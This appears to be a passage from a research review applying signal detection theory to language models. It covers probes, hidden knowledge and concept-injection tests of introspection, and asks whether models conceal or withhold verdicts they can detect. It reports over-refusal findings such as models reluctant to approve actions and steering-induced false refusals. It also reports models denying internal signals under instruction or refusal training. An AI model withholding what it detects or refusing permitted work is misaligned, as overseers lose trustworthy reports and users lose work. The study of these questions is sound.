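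Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. They moved the average margin from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and raised accuracy to 81.9%. The AUC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893, so the examples mostly moved the threshold rather than teaching the model to recognise valid conclusions. Letting the model write out its reasoning, which probably added some computation, raised accuracy more, to 90.2%.

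The probe's AUC was 0.964, 0.076 above that of the margins, and no change of threshold can close that gap. In the 8-billion-parameter model it was only 0.008. Villuri and colleagues use the comparison to sort uninformative answers into three groups:

| Diagnosis | Probe | Margin | What could repair the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | well above chance | well above chance | a new cut-off or a better prompt |
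| Concealed | well above chance | near chance | access to the internal states |
| Undetected | near chance | near chance | nothing, since there is no verdict to recover |

"Concealed" here means only that the readout misses the verdict, and implies nothing about a policy.

The high scores on the logic task partly reflect plausibility, because some false conclusions look implausible even without their premises. When the model saw only the conclusion, a probe on its states still reached an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 when it also saw the premises. The ant task controls for this, because the wrong position for one path is the right position for another, and the position alone gave an AUC of 0.500. The model again always answered YES. On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached an AUC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704, but on longer paths both fell almost to chance, so the method doesn't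 always find a hidden verdict when a model answers badly.

The other control replaces the one-word answer with a freely written conclusion. When correctness was labeled by a keyword rule, the ten visible text features had an AUC of 0.870 and the probes 0.856. When it was labeled by two judge models, the text features outperformed the probes by 12 to 13 points in a 4-billion-parameter model. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are visible without a probe.

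The threshold was probably not a learned habit of agreeing with the user, because the base version of the 0.6-billion-parameter model already answered YES almost every time, with an average margin 2.6 standard deviations above zero. It may not even have been a threshold for validity, because the model seems to have favoured the word YES itself. When the researchers negated the question, so that YES became the right answer to false conclusions, the model still mostly answered YES, and its accuracy fell to 38%.

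Across five models and 90 combinations of wording, answer words and option order, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero (a rank correlation of −0.93), while the AUC changed far less. But the threshold explanation failed when the answers were arbitrary letters. With B for a valid conclusion and A for an invalid one, a 4-billion-parameter model had a margin AUC of 0.03 in one option order, which means it ranked nearly every pair of valid and invalid conclusions in the wrong order.

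### Evidence in the wrong order

Adding a constant to every score changes which scores cross the threshold but not their order, so a threshold cannot reverse a good ranking. Laubrock found reversed rankings in a more natural task, judging whether a human or an AI had written a German text. The study tested six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and their post-trained versions, on short chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries. The score was the difference in log-probability between the answers "KI" (AI) and "Mensch" (human).

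Probes separated the texts well, with a median $d'$ of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the summaries. The answers were mostly near chance, and some were clearly below it. Post-trained Qwen3-8B had a $d'$ of −1.01 on the newspaper segments, so a randomly chosen AI text got a higher "KI" score than a randomly chosen human text only about 24% of the time.

Laubrock rightly concludes that a miscalibrated threshold, as in the logic test, cannot explain scores below chance. A respondent who avoids the right answer could score that low, but the chat messages suggest a simpler reason. Most post-trained models treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of an AI author, and the AI messages in this set happened to be less formal than the human ones.

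The models may also have "known" little about who wrote the texts. A classifier that used only word frequencies reached a $d'$ of 1.73 on the chats, better than the typical probe. A probe trained on the newspaper segments put the chats in the wrong order. The probes may detect little more than the style of each collection, which a person could also measure from the text.

Post-training made the authorship answers worse on average. With identical prompts, $d'$ fell in 14 of 18 comparisons, and the mean fall over the six model families was 0.34. With two further prompts the mean fall was 0.29, although changing the wording shifted individual results by about as much. Laubrock trained a model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,994 correctly labelled judgments of news texts. Its $d'$ rose from −0.06 to 2.18 on newspaper segments from other sources but fell from 0.04 to −0.58 on the chats,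 presumably because the model had learned what sets AI news apart and applied it to a different kind of text.

Post-training had the opposite effect on the negated statements about cities. The base version of Apertus, an open Swiss model, had a $d'$ of −0.88, and training it to imitate example dialogues raised this to 4.54, the highest value the test could register. The same stage of training raised OLMo 2 from 0.80 to 3.36. Both base models answered "False" almost every time, so their criterion was also extreme, but moving it would not have made Apertus rank true statements above false ones.

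Laubrock also trained a probe on plain statements such as "The city of Bokaro is in India" and applied it to the negated ones. In the two base models, it ranked the negated statements in the wrong order, as if the states it read reflected whether city and country match, regardless of the "not". In models trained on example dialogues, the same kind of probe ranked them correctly. The base models' answers may have drawn on the match between city and country rather than on the verdict that other probes found, which would explain the errors without a policy of hiding the truth.

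### Moving the criterion on purpose

If a model's silence is due to its criterion, something that changes only the criterion should end it. Psychologists often change how common the signal is. Suppose a share $p$ of the files is faulty and the observer wants as many right answers as possible. The best criterion is then

$$c = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

For the strict observer with a $d'$ of 1.05 and a $c$ of 1.80, this gives a $p$ of 13%. That observer misses nine errors in ten, yet its threshold is the right one for someone who believes that 13% of files are faulty. If only 1% are faulty, the best policy with such weak evidence is to report almost nothing. A model that rarely reports errors may therefore be using a threshold suited to rare errors.

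Laubrock told the models that AI had written either 20% or 80% of the texts. Raising the share from 20% to 80% should shift an ideal observer's log-odds by $\ln 16$, or 2.77, for every answer. The base models shifted by only 6% to 51% of that amount, while five of the six post-trained models shifted by 1.3 to 3.9 times that amount. The criterion shifted in 48 of 72 comparisons, always in the expected direction. The other 24 showed no shift because the model gave nearly every text the same answer at either share. Sensitivity also changed slightly, by 0.14 on average. In the 14 comparisons where the answers varied enough to measure both, the criterion shifted reliably every time and sensitivity did so in three.

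Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, studied how readily 44 open models approve an action. In a typical question, the model must decide whether to use a humidifier in a room that is either very dry or dangerously wet, and a fixed rule scores how much the tool would help. A model's sensitivity is how steeply its YES rate rises with this score, and its criterion is the score at which the fitted rate crosses one half. The researchers could determine the criterion well for 21 models, and 18 of those were too reluctant to approve actions.

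Part of that reluctance was a preference for the word NO. Dong and colleagues measured this preference separately by also asking reversed questions, such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", where NO means act. If the threshold is +4 in the ordinary wording and −3 in the reversed one, the threshold on the evidence is half their sum, 0.5, and the preference for NO is half their difference, 3.5. Four of the 16 models tested this way were close to that pattern. The other 12 remained reluctant even without the preference.

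They also showed that changing a model's weights can move its threshold. They steered a model towards acting, then trained the unsteered model to imitate the steered copy. In Qwen3-8B, the threshold went from +2.33 to −2.11, with no significant change in sensitivity. When they reversed the wording of the questions, they found that most of this shift was a stronger preference for YES. In two models, though, the training also moved decisions on tests without a YES/NO answer, and by more than a preference for YES alone did. Training can therefore make a model more or less forthcoming without changing its ability to detect, as a trained policy of withholding would require.

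Temperature is an even easier control to change, but it affects both $d'$ and $c$. It divides all logits by a number $T$ before sampling, so a high temperature makes unlikely answers more common. In the sales example, the margins of −2.2 and −5.1 give YES rates of 10% and 0.6% at $T = 1$, for a $d'$ of 1.2 and a $c$ of 1.9. At $T = 2$, the rates are 25% and 7%, and $d'$ drops to 0.8 and $c$ to 1.1. The margins are the same at both temperatures, so both drops come from added sampling noise.

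Longer answers bring a further problem. Cacioli tested three models on 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, for a total of 168,000 trials, and measured how well the average log-probability of each answer separated right answers from wrong ones. Between the lowest and highest temperature, the criterion shifted as predicted, but the AUC also rose by 0.07 to 0.15. The models had not learned anything, and one model's accuracy fell from 59.2% to 33.6%. Temperature changes which answer the model writes, so the researcher is no longer scoring the same trials.

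In Cacioli's study, a system prompt telling the models to be conservative hardly moved the criterion, though it produced some refusals and slightly lowered sensitivity. A criterion also depends on both the model and the prompt. Villuri and colleagues found that a cut-off fitted for one prompt wording gave only 63% to 75% accuracy on another wording whose average margin differed by two standard deviations.

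### Telling a threshold from a policy

Signal detection analysis is good at showing that a model has information, even if its answers don't reveal it. If the margins rank faulty files above correct ones, the information has reached the model's output scores, whatever answer it gives. The researcher must still rule out that the scores follow plausibility or style. If the margins rank the files at close to chance, the model may still have the information, since a probe may find the verdict elsewhere in the model. Graded scores are essential when the answers never vary, as in concept injection when a model always denies noticing anything and so has no hits and no false alarms.

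Showing that a model has access to the information requires a little more evidence. When researchers apply a cut-off to the logits, their classification improves, but the model still answers YES every time. The four worked examples are better evidence of access, because with them the model gave informative answers under an ordinary prompt. Sixteen labelled examples also improved many of Laubrock's models, though some post-trained ones stayed below chance on the chats.

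A strict criterion under a single prompt is weak evidence of a policy, because it could also come from a low prior probability for errors, a bias toward the word NO or a weakened signal. To show that an instruction is the cause, the researcher has to change the instruction and measure $d'$ and $c$ again. Suppose the sales model flags 70% of faulty files and 30% of correct ones. After the company tells it never to question a client's figures, it flags 10% and 1%. Its $d'$ is still 1.05, but $c$ has risen from 0 to 1.80. If the model's scores respond to the error itself, the instruction has stopped it from reporting errors that it can detect.

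If both rates had instead fallen to 10%, $d'$ in the answers would be zero, and the instruction might have stopped the model from checking the sums at all. The margins could help the researcher tell whether it did, because they may still differ between files with and without the error when the sampled words do not. If the provider doesn't release log-probabilities, the researcher can show the model pairs of files and ask which file in each pair contains the error, although the instruction may affect that answer too.

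## Does a probe that beats the answer show hidden knowledge?

When neither a model's answers nor its margins reveal a verdict, researchers often train a probe to look for one in the hidden states. If the probe does better than the answers, they may conclude that the model knows more than it says. In 2024, Orgad, Toker and colleagues reported in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* that a probe could pick out the right answer when the model wrote a wrong one. They took this as a hint that the model knew the right answer but something made it write another.

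### Knowledge as a ranking

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned the hint into a testable definition. They collect plausible answers to a question, score each answer by some method, and look at every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer. The model's knowledge of the fact, relative to that scoring method, is

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all correct–incorrect pairs}}.$$

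Suppose the question is who wrote *The Salt Ledger*, a novel by Ana Ruiz (both invented). The candidate answers are two correct forms of her name and three wrong names. Pairing each correct form with each wrong name gives six pairs.

| Answer | Chance that the model writes it | Chance that the model judges it correct | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana Ruiz (correct) | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| A. Ruiz (correct) | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
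| Tom Hale | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Ian Voss | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Lea Brandt | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| $K$ | 2/6 = 0.33 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 6/6 = 1 |

The first two scores are external because they use only the model's output probabilities. For the second, the researcher shows the model one proposed answer and asks whether it is correct. The probe score is internal because it uses hidden states. Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge when an internal score has a reliably higher average $K$ over many facts than every external score. In the example, the best external score reaches 0.67, so the relative gap is 50%. Each comparison is between answers to the same question, so a probe can't score higher by recognising which questions are easy.

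The researchers tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, which are hard to answer correctly by guessing. Each model wrote 1,000 answers per question at a temperature of 1, plus one answer by always choosing the most likely token. Another language model graded these answers against the dataset's answer. For 64% of the questions, the dataset's answer was not among the samples, so the researchers added it. They trained a linear probe on 2,000 other questions.

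The probe had the highest $K$ in all 12 combinations of model and question type. On average, its $K$ was 40% higher than that of the best external score, but the gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. The best external score was always the model's own judgment of a proposed answer. The models therefore showed some knowledge when checking answers that they had not shown when writing them.

### Answers that never came up in 1,000 samples

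For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 of the model's answers were wrong. In 9% of all questions, the model never wrote the correct answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong one once it was added. The share was 7.2% when Gekhman and colleagues also required the model to give the correct answer a probability below 1%. An answer with a 1% chance on each attempt would be missing from only about one in 23,000 sets of 1,000 samples, so most of these answers must have a probability far below 1%.

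The probe ranked the correct answer first in roughly one in six of the questions where none of the model's samples was correct. This is unlikely to be luck, since a random ranking against 50 wrong candidates would do so only 2% of the time. But the probe may have learned to prefer clean names in the dataset's style rather than true answers. Its correct training examples were answers generated by always choosing the likeliest token, and they exactly matched the dataset's wording. Its wrong examples were sampled at a temperature of 2, which tends to produce odd text. The correct answer that the researchers added to the candidates is in the dataset's style, while the wrong candidates are the model's own samples.

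The results for choosing among answers make this worry more serious. Always taking the most likely token gave the right answer 21.2% of the time on average. Picking the most probable of the 1,000 sampled answers gave 22.3%, and picking the one the probe scored highest gave 23.7%. The probe's accuracy rose to 32.0% only when the dataset's answer was in the pool. For Gemma, which had the largest gap in $K$, the probe's choice among samples beat the most probable one by half a percentage point. This pattern is expected if the models cannot write some answers they have stored, as Gekhman and colleagues argue, but it also fits a probe that responds to how the added answer looks.

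The paper's own worked example shows that a perfect ranking can require little knowledge. Asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma favoured BMW, which makes an engine called B58. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" above four wrong answers, which gives a $K$ of 1. But it scored "Volvo Buses" at 0.465, "Volvo" at 0.080 and "BMW Group" at 0.065, so it would have rejected every answer if it had judged each one separately. A rule that prefers answers sharing a word with the question would also have reached a $K$ of 1, without any model. That rule would not help with most questions about spouses, so it cannot explain the whole result.

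Even if the ranking reflects stored knowledge, 1,000 failures are evidence that the model can't access it, at least under the one wording the experiment used for each question. Other prompts might bring the answer out, as the first letter did with "unilateralism".

### How well was the output measured?

The size of any gap between the probe and the answer depends on how well the researcher measures the output. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) reported large gaps, but compared the hidden states with only one measure of the output.

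In one study, researchers recorded a model's hidden state for each of 50 multiple-choice questions followed by each possible answer. For every question, they subtracted the average state for the wrong answers from the state for the right one, then averaged these differences into a single direction. To answer a new question, they chose the option whose hidden state lay furthest along that direction. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, this raised the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-7B from 48% to 80%. They took this as a sign that models hold more information about correctness than their outputs use.

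The 48% came from cloze scoring, which scores each option by how probable its text is after the question, averaged over its tokens. The options never appear together in the prompt, and an option can score badly because its wording is unusual. The obvious alternative is to list the options as A, B, C and D and compare the model's scores for the four letters.

The experiment did not include that comparison, so part of the gap may come from cloze scoring being a poor measure of what the model can say. The result does not establish hidden knowledge because, in psychologists' terms, the direct measure may not have been exhaustive.

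Armstrong and colleagues found the largest improvements on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions. A direction derived from ARC-Challenge improved TruthfulQA accuracy by only 5 to 13 percentage points in the three smallest models, while one derived from 50 TruthfulQA examples improved it by about 38 to 45. The models might represent the truth about popular misconceptions separately from other truths. But right answers in TruthfulQA often deny a popular belief, and 50 examples could be enough to teach a classifier what such denials look like.

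The choice of output measure also matters for the 40% gap that Gekhman and colleagues found. The study's three external scores were each computed for one answer at a time, and the model received no labelled examples. Those scores don't show how much of the gap would remain if the model saw two candidate answers together, such as "Volvo Buses" and "BMW", after a few solved examples.

### What a probe can learn from its labels

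A probe may also learn the task from its training labels. With 4,096 numbers per hidden state, a linear classifier can fit almost any labelling of 4,000 examples, so high accuracy on the training data is not evidence of hidden knowledge. Testing on new questions shows whether the probe has only memorised its training examples, but not whether it has learned that certain names are usually right.

In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to measure this. For the questions about novels, a researcher would label each author's name "correct" or "wrong" at random, keep that label wherever the name appears, and train the same kind of probe on the random labels. If this probe scores 74% on new questions with familiar names, it can memorise names well, so a score of 78% on the real labels would be unimpressive. The difference between the two scores, here four points, is the probe's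 selectivity. A probe that scores 78% on the real task and 52% on the control is much better evidence that the hidden states contain information about correctness.

Gekhman and colleagues removed test questions from the training set and took extra care with spouses, whose names can appear in either the question or the answer. But the same record label can still be the right answer in both the training and test sets, which a control task would check for.

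A control task cannot detect real regularities in the text, such as the word "Volvo" in the question, because random labels destroy them. Detecting those requires a classifier that uses only the text, like the answer-text baseline that matched the probes of Villuri and colleagues. In one task from *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), for example, a model's reply was right or wrong depending on whether an identifier existed in a fixed knowledge base. A predictor given only the identifier reached an AUC of 0.983 for a Qwen model. Adding hidden states to a predictor that already used the available output-side information raised the AUC by only 0.002 for Qwen and 0.004 for a Llama model. Hidden states helped more on multiple-choice questions, where the gains were 0.029 and 0.060.

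*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found even less advantage in using hidden states when it compared them with features of the prompt, such as the category of the question. The hidden states improved predictions of correctness by 2.4 percentage points overall and worsened them by 2.5 points for obscure questions, both within the noise of the experiment. The paper plausibly argues that a model's late hidden states must contain its decision to refuse or make something up, but need not represent whether an answer is correct, because that depends on the world.

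Hidden states can also contain the information needed to work out an answer without containing the answer. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) trained linear models on hidden states with a few dozen labelled examples, and these often estimated economic statistics better than the language models' written answers did. The approach sometimes worked without any labels for the target statistic, by transferring what the linear model had learned from other statistics, which makes memorised labels a less likely explanation. But if a hidden state reflects a region's income and population density, the linear model could itself combine the two into a decent estimate of unemployment that the language model had never formed.

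### Could another model's hidden states do as well?

A text-only classifier may be too weak to pick up all the relevant information in the question, so a second language model is a stronger baseline. If the second model's hidden states predict the first model's successes as well as the first model's own hidden states do, the probe has probably learned which questions are hard rather than anything specific to the first model.

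Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (*Masked by Consensus*, 2026) ran this comparison with Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They recorded hidden states at the end of each question, before any answer, and trained probes to predict whether a given model would answer correctly. A self-probe used that model's own states, and a peer-probe used another model's. On the full test sets, self-probes had no reliable advantage over peer-probes. Gemma's self-probe looked better than the peer-probes on factual questions, but Gemma's states were also usually the best for predicting whether the other models would answer correctly.

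Ashuach and colleagues identified a weakness in this comparison. The models were either both right or both wrong on roughly 80% of factual questions. A peer-probe that perfectly detected only the peer's own success would therefore predict the other model's success about 80% of the time, which could hide a signal specific to one model. The researchers retested the same probes on the questions that only one of the two models answered correctly.

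On these questions, self-probes beat peer-probes in all nine combinations of three models and three factual datasets, but they had no advantage in mathematics. The factual advantage was close to zero in the early layers and grew towards the later ones, which would make sense if it reflects what each model retrieves from memory.

The advantage was small. When the comparison included a model with 32 billion parameters, the three smaller models' self-probes had AUCs that were higher by 0.015 to 0.034 averaged over layers, and by at most 0.081 at the best layer. For Gemma on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the difference of 0.034 closed 6.8% of the distance between the best peer-probe and a perfect score. That implies AUCs of about 0.50 for the peer-probe and 0.53 for the self-probe, so even the self-probe was barely better than guessing on these questions. The selection also works against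 the peer-probe, because any sign of the peer's success now leads to the wrong prediction. The result still suggests that models contain some private information about factual questions, since the same selection produced no gap in mathematics.

These probes also predict something different from an answer. A model could contain a strong signal that it will fail on a question but no trace of the right answer. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) found that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model has recalled something about the subject. For example, a model that gives the city where a scientist worked as her birthplace has recalled a real association and used it wrongly. The hidden states for such errors largely overlapped with those for correct answers, and standard detectors missed them. Errors without such an association formed separate clusters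 that detectors could find.

Probes trained on a model's ordinary right and wrong answers are especially prone to this confusion, because the model usually recalls something relevant when it is right and often recalls nothing when it is wrong. Gekhman and colleagues tried to avoid this with a design that is stronger than most on this point. They took both the right and the wrong training answers from questions the model could answer. Their probe also had to rank answers to the same question, where general familiarity with the subject helps little.

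### Information that the model does not use

If a probe passes all these tests, that is evidence that the model has the information. A researcher has to change the hidden states to find out whether the model's answer depends on that information.

Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, did this with 313 solvable mathematics problems and 1,102 variants made unsolvable by missing or contradictory information. One variant asks for the number of licence plates with two different letters that must also be the same. Llama-3.1-8B calculated an answer of 1,170 without pointing out the contradiction.

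For each model, they trained two probes on hidden states from the written solutions. The knowledge probe predicted whether the problem was solvable, and the verbalization probe predicted whether the model would treat it as solvable. On the licence plate problem, the knowledge probe indicated "unsolvable" and the verbalization probe indicated "solvable". Across seven models, the knowledge probe had AUCs of 0.66 to 0.87 and the verbalization probe had AUCs of 0.83 to 0.94. Their directions overlapped only partly, with cosine similarities of 0.26 to 0.65, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap.

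Calling the first direction "knowledge" overstates the evidence. Its labels came from the dataset, so it shows what a classifier can infer from the model's states, which already include the effects of the solution written so far. Removing or contradicting a condition may also leave cues in the wording that the classifier could use but that have little to do with solvability.

Steering results differed sharply between models. In Qwen3-4B, adding the directions to the hidden states made the model declare more problems unsolvable, including solvable ones. False refusals rose from about 1% to between 60% and 80% at high strengths, both for the verbalization direction and for the two directions combined. This looks more like a shift in the criterion than better use of what the model knows. Xiros and colleagues then steered only at tokens where the knowledge probe indicated "unsolvable", which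 kept false refusals low and still increased correct ones. But they used the probe to choose when to push the model towards refusing, so the result shows that the probe is useful but is weaker evidence about whether the model could have used the same signal unaided.

In Gemma-4-31B and Llama-3.1-8B, steering along the probes' directions changed the probes' readings as intended but did not significantly change the refusal rate at any strength. The models might still use the information in another layer or another form, so this is evidence only about those directions. But it is enough reason not to infer that a model could have reported information just because a probe can read it.

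A successful intervention can also have more than one explanation. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) shifted the activations of Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, along directions learned for truthfulness. Its truthfulness on TruthfulQA rose from 32.5% to 65.1%, so the directions influenced its answers. The researchers also found a trade-off with helpfulness, however, and a model can score higher for truthfulness on that benchmark by giving more noncommittal answers. To show that an answer draws on a specific fact, an intervention should change that answer in the predicted direction and leave unrelated answers alone.

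Ordinary prompts gave better evidence of access in the solvability study than steering did. When Xiros and colleagues told the models that a problem might be unsolvable, refusals on unsolvable problems rose in every model, while refusals on solvable problems stayed low. A simple bias towards refusing would have raised both. For Gemma, a stronger hint that the problem was very likely unsolvable changed only the verbalization probe's verdict in 55.2% of cases and only the knowledge probe's in 8.4%. The hint seems mostly to have changed how the models used or stated information they already had, although in some cases it may have led them to check a problem they would otherwise have solved mechanically.

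That pattern, in which the stated verdict changes while the internal signal mostly stays the same, resembles what a policy of withholding would produce. But the standard prompt didn't tell the models to hide that a problem was unsolvable. It told them to solve the problem step by step and give a final answer, so a model that did this may have been following the request. Neither a better probe nor stronger steering could show whether a model has a policy of withholding. Suppose a probe finds the wrong total in the sales file, and steering along its direction makes the model mention the error. Both results could occur whether the company had forbidden such remarks, the model had a habit of writing smooth summaries, or the signal was too weak to affect the answer without steering. Even in tests on models known to conceal something, the evidence for a policy comes from how the researchers trained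 or instructed the model, and the probe only shows whether the concealed information can be read from the model's internal state.

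## Do models notice changes to their own activations that they deny?

Researchers who use probes have to establish what a model knows before they can test whether it reports it, and many objections to probe studies concern that first step. Concept injection avoids much of this problem because the experimenter creates the signal. The experimenter alters a model's activations in some trials but not others, and asks the model in every trial whether anything happened. Knowing which trials contained the signal, the experimenter can score each answer as a hit, a miss, a false alarm or a correct denial, as in a test of whether someone saw a faint flash.

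### How an injection works

The experimenter first needs a vector that stands for a concept. To get one for "bread", Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded a Claude model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for the same request about other words. During the test, a program adds this vector to the hidden states at one layer:

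$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

Here $h$ is the original hidden state, $v$ is the concept vector and $\alpha$ is the strength of the injection. If three of the numbers in $h$ are 1.0, −0.5 and 2.0, the matching numbers in $v$ are 0.3, 0.8 and 0, and $\alpha$ is 2, then the numbers in $h$ become 1.6, 1.1 and 2.0. The later layers process the altered numbers, but the prompt text stays the same.

The model is told that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half the trials. It is then asked whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. A trial counts as a success only if the model names the concept correctly and claims detection before mentioning it, since otherwise the model could have worked out the answer from its own words.

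Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when Lindsey injected at the best strength and layer (about two thirds of the way through the model). The production models never claimed an injection in 100 trials without one. A true false-alarm rate of 3% could still produce no false alarms in 100 trials, but the 20% success rate would be well above that.

For the remaining 80% or so of injections, the model did not give a correct report. The answers alone can't show whether the injection left no trace or a trace that the model did not report, so researchers working with open models also examined the layers between the injection and the output.

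### A signal that fades before the answer

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) used the 64-layer model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They injected a concept vector only while the model processed the first part of a conversation, and removed it before asking about the injection. A transformer stores intermediate results for earlier tokens, so the model's answer could draw on traces of the injection but not on an ongoing disturbance. The researchers had also fixed the model's earlier reply in advance, so it contained no clue.

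With the bare question, the average probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. The logit lens, however, showed a large difference between injected and clean trials, which appeared around layer 48 and peaked around layers 58 to 62. In those peak layers, the probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100%, but it fell sharply in the last two or three layers.

The researchers then added a document to the prompt that explained how a transformer can draw on its earlier internal states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% after an injection, but only to 0.8% without one.

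If the bare question had merely set a very strict threshold, the document should have changed $c$ and left $d'$ alone. For the bare question, $z(0.003) = -2.75$ and $z(0.002) = -2.88$, so

$$d' = 0.13, \qquad c = 2.81.$$

With the document, $z(0.399) = -0.26$ and $z(0.008) = -2.41$, so

$$d' = 2.15, \qquad c = 1.33.$$

Sensitivity and the threshold both changed, but the change in sensitivity accounts for most of the rise in the hit rate. If $d'$ had stayed at 0.13 and only the threshold had moved, the hit rate with the document would have been about 1.1% instead of 39.9%. If $d'$ had been 2.15 under the bare question, with a threshold strict enough for 0.2% false alarms, the model would have detected 23% of injections. Because the published rates are rounded, the $d'$ of 0.13 could be anywhere from 0 to 0.27, but that does not affect the conclusion.

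These figures describe only the model's answers. Every clean trial with a given prompt uses the same text, so its logit margin is constant and the only noise comes from sampling a word. For that reason, the log-odds of "yes" are worth checking too. Based on the average probabilities, the injection raised the log-odds by about 0.4 under the bare question and 4.4 with the document. On clean trials, the document raised them by only 1.4. The document seems to have let much more of the signal through to the answer, which a shift in the threshold alone would not do.

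Results with other prompts make it doubtful that the document taught the model how to introspect. When the researchers asked, "Does some concept seem particularly salient to you right now?", average accuracy on injected and clean trials was 68% without any document and 84% with meaningless Latin filler. Falsely telling the model that they had changed its weights worked about as well as the true explanation.

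In Llama-3.3-70B, the document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, largely because the model said "yes" in 97% of trials without an injection. These figures imply a hit rate of about 73%, so the model was less likely to say "yes" when there was an injection.

### The circuit behind "No"

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) used 500 concepts to look for the source of the denials in Gemma3-27B. They found features in the later feed-forward layers that push the model towards "No", and called these features gates. A typical gate is most active when there is no injection, and becomes less active as the injection gets stronger. Many features in earlier layers each respond to some kinds of injection and suppress the gates. If the gates are suppressed enough, the model can answer "Yes".

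To test this, the researchers reset the gates to their normal level during injected trials, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They also copied the gates' activity from injected trials into clean ones, which made the model claim an injection in up to 25.1% of them. When the researchers started the model's answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought", resetting the gates had a much smaller effect on how often it named the concept, which fell from 57.7% of trials to 46.2%.

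Without post-training, Gemma answered "yes" in 42.3% of clean trials and about 40% of injected ones, so its answers did not distinguish the two. The gating pattern was also much weaker in this base model. These results count against the idea that the base model reports injections accurately and post-training merely suppresses those reports.

Checkpoints of another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, show when this changes. After supervised fine-tuning on example dialogues, OLMo was still more likely to claim an injection on clean trials than on injected ones. The next stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains a model to favour the better answer in each pair. After DPO, false alarms fell to about zero, and the hit rate exceeded the false-alarm rate by 9.8 percentage points. In smaller training runs, this improvement required comparing good answers with bad ones. Training on the good answers alone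 did not produce it, and neither did randomly swapping which answer was better.

Macar and colleagues suspected that training models to refuse requests also teaches them to deny having thoughts. When they removed the direction in Gemma's activations that mediates refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The rates after removal give a sensitivity $d'$ of 1.81 and a criterion $c$ of 0.55. These values can't be calculated exactly for the original model because it had no observed false alarms, but a true false-alarm rate of 0.12% would give it the same $d'$ and a $c$ of 2.14. A test needs several thousand clean trials to reliably distinguish 0.12% from much smaller rates. This result, unlike the one in Qwen 32B, is therefore compatible with a change in the criterion alone.

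They also trained a single bias vector, which they added to Gemma's activations on every trial. When one of 400 concepts was injected during training, the target answer reported a thought about that concept. When nothing was injected, the target answer was a denial. On 100 other concepts, the vector raised detection by 74.7 percentage points without producing any false alarms. Because the vector is the same on every trial, it cannot contain information about whether an injection has occurred. The rest of the model must supply that information, so this is good evidence that the original model detected far more injections than it reported.

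Success with a trained vector is weaker evidence that the model could have reported the injections under an ordinary prompt. Macar and colleagues think the vector mainly makes the model report more assertively, but it was trained specifically for this task. Full fine-tuning could even more easily create a new mechanism. In *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model detected 1.2% of injections before fine-tuning. Afterward it detected them reliably, even when the injection lasted for only one token.

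### Noticing something without knowing what

A model may notice an injection without being able to identify the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B on 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent responses and Llama in 31.7%. Neither reported one in a few dozen trials without an injection. The rate of correct identification was at most 13.9% for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama at any layer.

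Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 (74.8%) were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Qwen has a general preference for this word, and gave it a probability of 97% when simply asked to name a word. Even without "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the concepts the researchers had injected. If Qwen had a vague idea of the injected concept, its wrong guesses should have been related to that concept.

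The timing of the guesses supports the same conclusion. Qwen often claimed detection in its first word. "Apple" and other wrong guesses came after about 12 words, while correct ones came after about 43 words for injections at layer 35. When the researchers stopped injecting before the answer began, detection hardly changed, but for injections at later layers the model mentioned the concept much less often. Naming the concept therefore seems to depend partly on the injection continuing to push the model towards related words.

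*Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (Morris and Plunkett, 2025) raises the general problem that an intervention can produce an accurate self-report by a route that bypasses the state the report describes. For example, injecting a "bread" vector makes the model more likely to say "bread" whether or not it has noticed anything. The vector doesn't obviously make the model more likely to say that an injection took place, so detecting the injection is a better test than naming the word.

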